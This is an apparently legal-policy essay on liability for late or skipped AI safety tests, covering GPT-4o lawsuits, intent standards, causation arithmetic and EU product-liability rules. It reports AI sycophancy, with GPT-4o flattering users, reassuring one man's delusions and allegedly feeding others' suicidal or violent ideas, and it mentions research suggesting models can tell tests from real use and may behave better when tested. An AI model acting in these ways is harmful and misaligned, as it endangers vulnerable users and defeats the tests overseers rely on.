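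Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025. According to a press release quoted in MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI "knowingly released GPT-4o prematurely" despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide at 23, filed one of the suits. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) uses their case to illustrate the range of legal theories, since they accuse OpenAI of deliberately aiding a suicide as well as of selling a defective product. It is normal to plead several states of mind in one case. If the parents can't prove intent, they can still win on a claim that doesn't require it.

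Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner, says ChatGPT convinced him over several weeks in May 2025 that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. He says he asked it for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) on his behalf blames an "intentional decision to curtail safety testing and rush ChatGPT onto the market". The *Amended Complaint* (2025) for Jacob Lee Irwin, another of the seven plaintiffs, uses the same words.

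These complaints accuse OpenAI directly of deliberate delay, but the opening of Brooks's complaint doesn't say which test OpenAI cut or why. On the next page it calls Altman's strategy "reckless", a lesser accusation. Even if OpenAI cut testing on purpose, it may only have wanted to launch sooner. That would be knowing delay at most, and the complaint's opening doesn't allege that OpenAI feared what a particular test would show.

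Two other suits against OpenAI concern a single murder-suicide. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. Her estate sued in a California court and his in a federal one. On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to dismiss the federal suit or pause it until the other was over. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he reasoned that whether GPT-4o's design caused her death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused his. He didn't decide whether either claim was true.

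The state cases have moved slowly. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy agreed that twelve of them, including the Raines', should be handled together. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported this and that the Raines and Adams's estate opposed it. The order also froze the cases until they had a new judge, so neither side could argue over whether the complaints were legally sound. By August the group included 19 suits, and Tech Justice Law expects the four it filed in October to join them. The rulings reported by early December 2026 were procedural. No settlement or trial date appears to have been announced.

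### OpenAI's defences

In the Raine case, OpenAI has argued that Adam misused ChatGPT and that its own liability is limited (Malik, *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*). It has made similar arguments against plaintiffs who say ChatGPT encouraged or helped the gunman in a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI says it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also told the court that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

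If these arguments succeed, a court may never have to decide whether OpenAI tested GPT-4o properly. The exception is the claim that ChatGPT isn't a product. If that claim succeeds, it would defeat strict liability, which largely ignores how a company behaved. The plaintiffs would then depend more on negligence, and the testing schedule could become central to the case.

### Whose knowledge counts

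A company has no mind of its own, so the law has to decide whose thoughts count as the company's. For negligence this is fairly easy, because an employer is generally responsible for its employees' carelessness in doing their jobs. Section 3294 is much stricter, because the required state of mind must be that of an officer, director or managing agent.

With GPT-4o, the preparedness team warned Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that time would be tight. She was probably senior enough for the warning to count under section 3294. But the warning concerned catastrophic risks, and the managers had agreed to launch an older version if the tests went badly. Both facts make it harder to say that the managers consciously disregarded a danger to vulnerable users.

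Sometimes no one at a company knows all the relevant facts. One employee may know that a biology test is unfinished, while another knows that the model will be released on Friday. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add together what different employees knew. Other American courts have been unwilling to find an intent to deceive this way, and with good reason. When two employees each know half of the facts, the company may be badly run, but neither employee has decided to mislead anyone.

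European law may require regulators to prove less. In a 2023 data-protection case, *Deutsche Wohnen*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that authorities can fine a company for an intentional or negligent breach even if its management didn't know about it or take part. If the court reads Article 101 the same way, a developer couldn't escape a fine by keeping its executives ignorant of the testing schedule.

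American law has a separate doctrine, *wilful blindness*, for people who keep themselves ignorant. The U.S. Supreme Court defined it in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a case about a company that had copied a rival's deep fryer. The company hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents but didn't tell him it was a copy. The court held that people count as knowing a fact if they believe it is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

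This doctrine describes avoidant delay almost exactly. A manager who thinks her model will probably cross a danger threshold, and postpones the test to avoid knowing, could count as knowing that it does. The doctrine wouldn't cover a manager who had no particular expectation and only wanted to save a month. *Global-Tech* was a patent case, so whether its rule applies to an AI developer would depend on the law under which the claim is brought.

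Managers rarely write down that they fear a test result, so juries usually infer what they knew from documents and conduct. The classic Californian example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), about a Ford Pinto that caught fire after another car hit it from behind. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and the company had put off cheap improvements. The appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge had reduced from $125 million.

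The tests were some of the strongest evidence against Ford. Without them, the victims would have found it harder to prove that Ford knew of the danger. A rule that punishes companies only for dangers they knew about therefore gives them a reason not to find out. The doctrine of wilful blindness removes that reason only when a company already strongly suspects a danger.

### Should the law require intent?

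The best argument for requiring intent is that honest people misjudge which tests matter. Once someone has been hurt, the test that would have caught the problem looks obviously necessary. Jurors who know the outcome may find it hard to imagine the position of a reasonable manager who didn't know it before the release. An intent requirement protects that manager. It also reserves the word "deliberate" for people who meant to delay the tests, since being accused of avoiding a test result is much worse than being accused of poor planning.

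A second argument is that safety teams should be able to disagree openly, for example by writing "I don't think a week is enough", without creating evidence for a lawsuit. If every overruled warning led to punitive damages, managers would soon ask staff to give warnings orally instead of in writing.

But an intent requirement protects open debate less than it seems to. An injured person needs those emails to prove intent, so the company's lawyers will worry about them most under a rule that requires it. Under strict liability, the injured person can win without them. That person's lawyers would still want them to seek punitive damages, but the emails would matter less to the case.

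The main objection to requiring intent is that intent is hard to prove, as the public accusations against developers show. The people who know why a test was delayed work for the company, and a wish to keep the launch date can explain almost any missing test. A strict intent requirement would clear nearly every developer, including some that had acted deliberately. It would also favor developers that keep the fewest records over more careful rivals that hand over a full account of their internal arguments.

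If a missing test would have shown that a chatbot encourages delusions, its users are in the same danger whether a manager feared the result or forgot to book the machines. It is reasonable to consider the company's motive before punishing it, but much less reasonable to make users prove that motive before anyone runs the test or compensates them.

### Different consequences for different states of mind

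Measures that punish a developer should require more fault than measures that repair the problem, which should require little or none. Existing laws already do parts of this. The table below shows one way to combine them when a safety test was needed but missing at release.

| What the evidence shows | Kind of delay | Suitable consequence | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| only that the test was missing | unknown | finish the test, limit the model until then and compensate anyone it injured | strict liability |
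| negligence | careless | a moderate fine as well | Article 101 |
| conscious disregard | knowing | a heavy fine or punitive damages | section 3294 |
| intent to avoid the result | avoidant | the heaviest penalties, and a presumption that the result would have been bad | Rule 37(e) |

Under this approach, a developer that honestly misjudged its schedule would have to correct the mistake, but nobody would treat the developer as a wrongdoer. Investigators could also act without proving a motive, which they usually can't do.

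A company with no emails might still pass off knowing delay as carelessness, so it could still benefit from keeping poor records. Presuming that a missing record hides a deliberate delay would be too harsh, since honest teams in a hurry also skip the paperwork. It would be fairer to make the record compulsory. A developer that postpones a planned safety test could have a few days to write down the reason, the new date and the name of whoever approved the change. Failing to do so would bring a fixed fine, whatever the reason for the delay. The fine would have to be large enough that a company with something to hide wouldn't simply pay it.

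## What harm must the delay have caused?

When a safety test is late, a fault it would have caught may injure someone. The people deciding about the model may also lack information they should have had, which is a harm even if the model later turns out to be safe. Either harm could count as prejudice, but they require different evidence, and a rule that counts only injuries would exclude every late test after which no one was injured.

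### Injury and lost information

The hypothetical company released its model on 1 June and finished its cyberattack test on 20 June. If the test showed that the model lacked the dangerous ability, the delay injured nobody. But on 1 June the board approved the release and a hospital connected the model to its network, both without knowing the result. They guessed right, but they lost the chance to use the result in their decisions, like a house buyer whose survey arrives after the sale.

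Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that the goal of testing before release is "to assess the risks of deployment to inform release decisions". A result that arrives on 20 June can help the hospital decide whether to keep the model, but it comes too late to inform the board's decision.

When a manager postpones a test because she fears the result, the directors and customers she didn't tell lose information, but she is hardly a victim of the delay herself. If the company tells the directors and customers that the test is unfinished, they lose less, because they can wait or limit how they use the model.

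The size of the loss can sometimes be estimated with the "rule of three", which drug researchers use for side effects that never appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that if none of *n* participants had the side effect, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/*n*. Suppose a developer stops a test after 2,500 clean runs instead of the planned 10,000. The upper limit on the fault's probability is then about 1 in 833, whereas 10,000 clean runs would have lowered it to about 1 in 3,333. The board approved the release with a limit four times as high as it should have had, whether or not the fault exists.

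That rule works for a fault somebody has thought of. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, propose a method for faults nobody has thought of. After each run, the developer calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next run will show a kind of failure nobody has seen, and stops testing when the limit is low enough. This limit is designed to hold whenever the developer stops, unlike ordinary statistical limits, which become unreliable if someone keeps checking them and stops at a convenient moment. If a company had set itself a target of 1 in 1,000 and released the model when the limit was still 1 in 200, the gap would be a fair measure of what its managers didn't know. The method needs test tasks that resemble real use, or a known way to correct for the difference, and it doesn't measure how bad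 a new failure would be.

### From a late test to an injury

Suppose a model occasionally recommends a dangerous dose of a common medicine, and a user follows the advice and is badly poisoned. To blame her injury on a late test, she would have to show four things:

1. Without the delay, the developer would have run the test before release.
2. The test would have found the fault.
3. The developer would have acted on the result.
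4. That action would have prevented her injury.

The argument that the delay caused harm is only as strong as its weakest step. The developer might show that the only qualified laboratory had closed for the month, so the test would have been late anyway. Even if the test had been on time, the developer might have responded to the results with a filter that missed the user's question.

The third link could let a company defend itself by proving its own recklessness. If its managers were so determined to launch that no test result would have stopped them, the missing test made no difference to the injury. To prevent this defense, a court could ask what the developer's own safety framework required after a bad result, or what a reasonable developer would have done, instead of what these managers would have done.

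### What fifteen more days would have found

The second link can be worked out with illustrative numbers. Suppose the dangerous advice appears in 1 of every 10,000 runs, and the testers can make 500 runs a day. In five days they make 2,500 runs, and their chance of seeing the fault at least once is

1 − 0.9999^2,500 ≈ 22%.

In twenty days, testers make 10,000 runs, and the chance of discovery rises to about 63%. Stopping after five days lowers that chance by 41 percentage points. If the developer would have acted on the discovery half the time, and that action would always have worked, stopping early lowers the chance of prevention by about 20 points.

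A court would know that the first five days of testing found nothing. The other fifteen days would have had a 53% chance of finding the fault (1 − 0.9999^7,500), and halving that gives about a 26% chance of preventing the harm. In an ordinary American civil claim, the poisoned user has to show that prevention was more likely than not, so she would lose, even though more testing would probably have exposed the fault. She could instead ask for about a quarter of her losses, in proportion to the lost chance. Courts in some American states allow similar claims by patients whose doctors negligently missed a diagnosis, but this isn't the general rule.

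The answer depends heavily on how rare the fault is.

| How often the fault appears | Chance of seeing it in 5 days | Chance of seeing it in 20 days | Points lost by stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 runs | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 92% | nearly 100% | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 22% | 63% | 41 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 10% | 7 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.02% | 0.1% | less than 0.1 |

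Fifteen extra days of testing matter most for moderately rare faults, because testers will find common ones in the first week and will probably miss very rare ones even with a month. A fault that is rare in testing may still occur often once the model is in wide use. If people have a million relevant conversations with the model every day, a fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations will occur about ten times a day.

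OpenAI's researchers found the same limit with far bigger samples. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model and had a newer one write the next reply. They point out that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to reveal a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. With about 700,000 conversations, they calculated that they could detect new kinds of misbehaviour down to a rate of about 0.003%, assuming their audit picks up anything that happens at least ten times.

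### How far to trust the calculation

The figures in the table hold only if the runs are independent, the test recognises the fault when it appears, and the testers have constant access. These conditions may not be met. Five hundred rewordings of one question may be equivalent to far fewer than 500 independent runs. If the testers' software spots the dangerous dose only half the time, the chance of finding a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs falls to 12% in five days and 39% in twenty. A broken connection reduces the number of runs.

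The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as with users. Williams and colleagues asked an AI model to tell tests from real conversations. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. This doesn't prove that models behave better when they notice a test, but some may. If the dangerous advice appeared only a tenth as often in testing as with users, the 1-in-100,000 row would apply, and stopping early would lose 7 points instead of 41.

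Other errors go the opposite way. Testers with fifteen more days wouldn't spend them all repeating the same runs, because they could also design a better test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, illustrates how much this can matter. Imagine an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, that one failure is as reassuring as about 4,400 clean runs of an ordinary benchmark looking for a 1-in-1,000 fault. (Kaur works for a security company's research lab, and the success rates are invented.)

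Testers can also learn about a fault before it appears. Jones and colleagues measured how likely each prompt was to draw out a harmful answer, even when the model hadn't given one, and extrapolated from the riskiest prompts. With 900 prompts they forecast the worst risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. A five-day test using this method might give a useful warning about a fault that, by the simple calculation, it would probably miss.

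An expert witness could therefore argue for a much higher or lower number than 26% and be hard to refute. The calculation is still useful for ruling out the extremes. Nobody should blame a short testing window for missing a fault that appears once in 10 million runs, and a developer can't blame bad luck if its test missed one that appears once in 100.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

More testing time helps only if the testers are looking for the right thing. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

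The update's automated evaluations generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour. The small number of users who were given the new version in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with other users', seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but had no evaluation for it in the release process. The company released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease, and later said this was "the wrong call".

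In his blog post *2nd May 2025*, Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and the A/B test over the expert testers. That seems right about the decision itself, but the testers had only a vague worry to set against several good scores. A score for sycophancy would have given the managers something definite to weigh.

Another two weeks of the same tests probably wouldn't have helped. They might even have made things worse, since people often like flattery and a longer A/B test could have produced more enthusiastic users. The missing test, for sycophancy, was short and cheap. Adler later ran a set of public sycophancy tests in about an hour.

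A test for sycophancy would very likely have found a fault that was obvious within days of the launch. OpenAI might well have acted on the result, since good numbers were its reason for launching. Holding the update back would have left users with the previous version, which OpenAI restored anyway. So most of the chain is fairly strong, but the company's account doesn't identify anyone who was injured. A shorter notice, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, acknowledges that sycophantic conversations can "cause distress" and mentions 500 million weekly users. With that many people exposed, it is likely that the update hurt some of them, but no individual could win a claim on that basis alone. (The wrongful-death suits over GPT-4o mainly attack its original launch and its guidelines.)

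The loss of information is much easier to show. The managers approved the update without measuring a risk they had already discussed. Users had no chance to be wary, because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it proactively. Still, on the published evidence, this was not deliberate delay. OpenAI didn't move or cut a planned sycophancy test, and nothing suggests that anyone thought one was necessary at the time.

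### The case for proving actual harm

American courts generally expect an injured person to prove that a product was defective and that the defect hurt them. Showing that the company didn't test it is rarely enough. Bexis (2010), a blogger who writes from the defence side of product cases, lists more than 50 rulings against treating "failure to test" as a separate claim. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court set aside a verdict because the carmaker couldn't be liable for failing to test a product that had no defect. In *Jones v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1985), another California appeals court refused to presume that studies Ortho hadn't done would have shown that its contraceptive caused the claimed injury.

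The best argument for this rule is that a company should compensate people only for injuries its delay caused. If no realistic test would have caught the dangerous dose, the poisoned user may have a good claim about the model's design, but the delay didn't cause her injury. The rule also keeps courts from punishing companies for lapses that had no effect. *Lovasco* applies a similar rule to delay before criminal charges.

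Bexis's list was compiled for defence lawyers and is incomplete. *Avoiding product liability claims* reports that many courts have held manufacturers liable when the court could identify a test the company hadn't run that would have exposed the defect. It says the law is unclear on whether the injured person has to prove that such a test existed. These rulings are compatible with those on Bexis's list, since they still involve a defective product, but they put more weight on what the company could have found out.

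The main objection is that a company can benefit from its own ignorance. Wagner (1997) made this argument about chemicals in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*. At the time, more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research. Manufacturers had a reason not to study their products, because the research might produce evidence that would ruin them, and without it victims couldn't prove what had made them ill. Wagner distinguished questions that science can't answer from those left unanswered because nobody paid for the research, but courts made victims bear the burden of both.

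AI developers are in a somewhat different position, because a chatbot usually leaves a transcript. The poisoned user can show what the model told her without laboratory evidence. It is harder for her to show what the missing test would have found and what the managers would have done about it, and the developer has nearly all the evidence on both.

### The case for presuming harm

A broad presumption of harm would have a court treat every missing test as if it had hurt someone, which is hard to defend. Under a narrower presumption, a person would still have to show an injury of the kind the test was meant to detect. The court would then presume that the test would have prevented the injury, unless the developer showed otherwise.

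The European Union's new product-liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), works in a similar way. A claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court must presume a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the damage in question, or if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence as the directive requires. Once the defect is established, the court presumes it caused any damage typical of such a defect. The company can rebut each presumption. The claimant still has to show real damage, such as an injury, a medically recognised psychological harm or the loss of property.

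A missing AI test might not trigger the presumption of a defect. The claimant would have to persuade the court that the AI Act's duty to evaluate a model counts as a safety requirement under the directive, and that it is meant to protect against the injury she suffered. A duty to look for dangers that could spread across Europe might not cover one person's overdose. The directive is also too new to settle the older disputes over GPT-4o and o3.

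One of its defences is also relevant to late tests. A company escapes liability if the scientific knowledge of the time would not have allowed anyone to discover the defect. This standard is objective, so a developer couldn't use the defence merely because its own staff hadn't looked. This is close to Wagner's distinction between questions that science can't answer and those that nobody bothered to answer.

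Critics of presumed harm object that it punishes harmless slips. Anthropic once finished a set of evaluations three days late, apparently with no effect on anyone, and presuming that the delay hurt somebody would be absurd. The narrow presumption avoids that result because it applies only after an injured person comes forward. But it could still be unfair to a developer whose test was one day late, if the model then hurt someone through a fault that the test would have missed.

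In such a case, a developer that has kept the released version of the model can rebut the presumption more easily than the government could in *Doggett*, by running the planned test several times and counting how often the fault appears. If it appears in one run out of ten, the test would probably have missed it, and the delay probably made no difference. An independent evaluator should do these runs, because the developer would have an incentive to do them badly.

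### The case for requiring no harm

Regulators can act on a late test before anyone is hurt if the law lets them, as it does with drug studies and online platforms' risk assessments. The strongest reason to allow this for AI is that some tests check whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the first proof of harm might be thousands of deaths. A rule that applies only after someone is hurt is no use against a danger of that size, and compensation afterwards would be worth little.

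This rule also protects the people who lost information. By 1 June, the board and the hospital had already gone without the information the cyberattack test could have provided, and the reassuring result on 20 June didn't undo that. A regulator only needs to find out whether the test was due and whether it was finished, without arguing about what the managers would have done.

The objection about harmless slips applies here too, but it is mostly an objection to large fines. A regulator can order a company to finish the test and fine it little or nothing. A more serious problem is that a company could satisfy the rule by running the wrong tests. OpenAI finished its planned checks before releasing the April 2025 update, so a regulator that only compared dates would have found no violation.

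Regulation and compensation should have different rules. A regulator shouldn't have to wait for an injury before making a developer finish a required test. Someone seeking compensation should have to show an injury, but shouldn't have to reconstruct a test the developer chose not to run. The narrow presumption suits compensation claims well because the developer can rebut it with evidence that only the developer has.

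### Treating an untested danger as real

A developer can avoid many of these disputes by assuming, until a test is finished, that the model has the dangerous capability being tested. From 1 June, the hypothetical company could treat its model as capable of serious cyberattacks, withhold the tools an attacker would need, and give access only to customers it has checked. If the test on 20 June has a bad result, the restrictions are already in place. If the result is reassuring, the company lifts them, and its customers have gone without some features for 19 days.

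This gives the company a reason to finish the test, because a good result would let it sell more. Under the causation rule that Wagner criticised, the company is better off not testing. The EU Code's safety margin for weak tests relies on a similar idea, though it doesn't require a developer to assume the worst about every untested danger.

The approach works badly for very rare faults, because a clean test may never be enough to lift the restrictions. Kaur considers testers who can make at most 100,000 runs and want to tell a dangerous model from one with half its fault rate. If the dangerous model shows the fault less than about once in 72,000 runs, even 100,000 clean runs won't double the odds that the model is the safer one. The developer would then need other evidence, such as a skilled attempt to draw the ability out, or the restrictions could become permanent.

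A company also can't rely on a safeguard it hasn't tested. If it hasn't checked whether its filters block questions about nerve agents, for example, it would have to restrict access in some other way or postpone the release.

Assuming the worst about every conceivable fault would prevent any model from being released, so the assumption has to be limited to dangers that the developer's framework names or that its staff have seriously raised. Sycophancy would have qualified in April 2025, since OpenAI's staff had already discussed it. Postponing the release for an hour-long test would have done OpenAI little harm, because customers could have kept using the previous version of GPT-4o.
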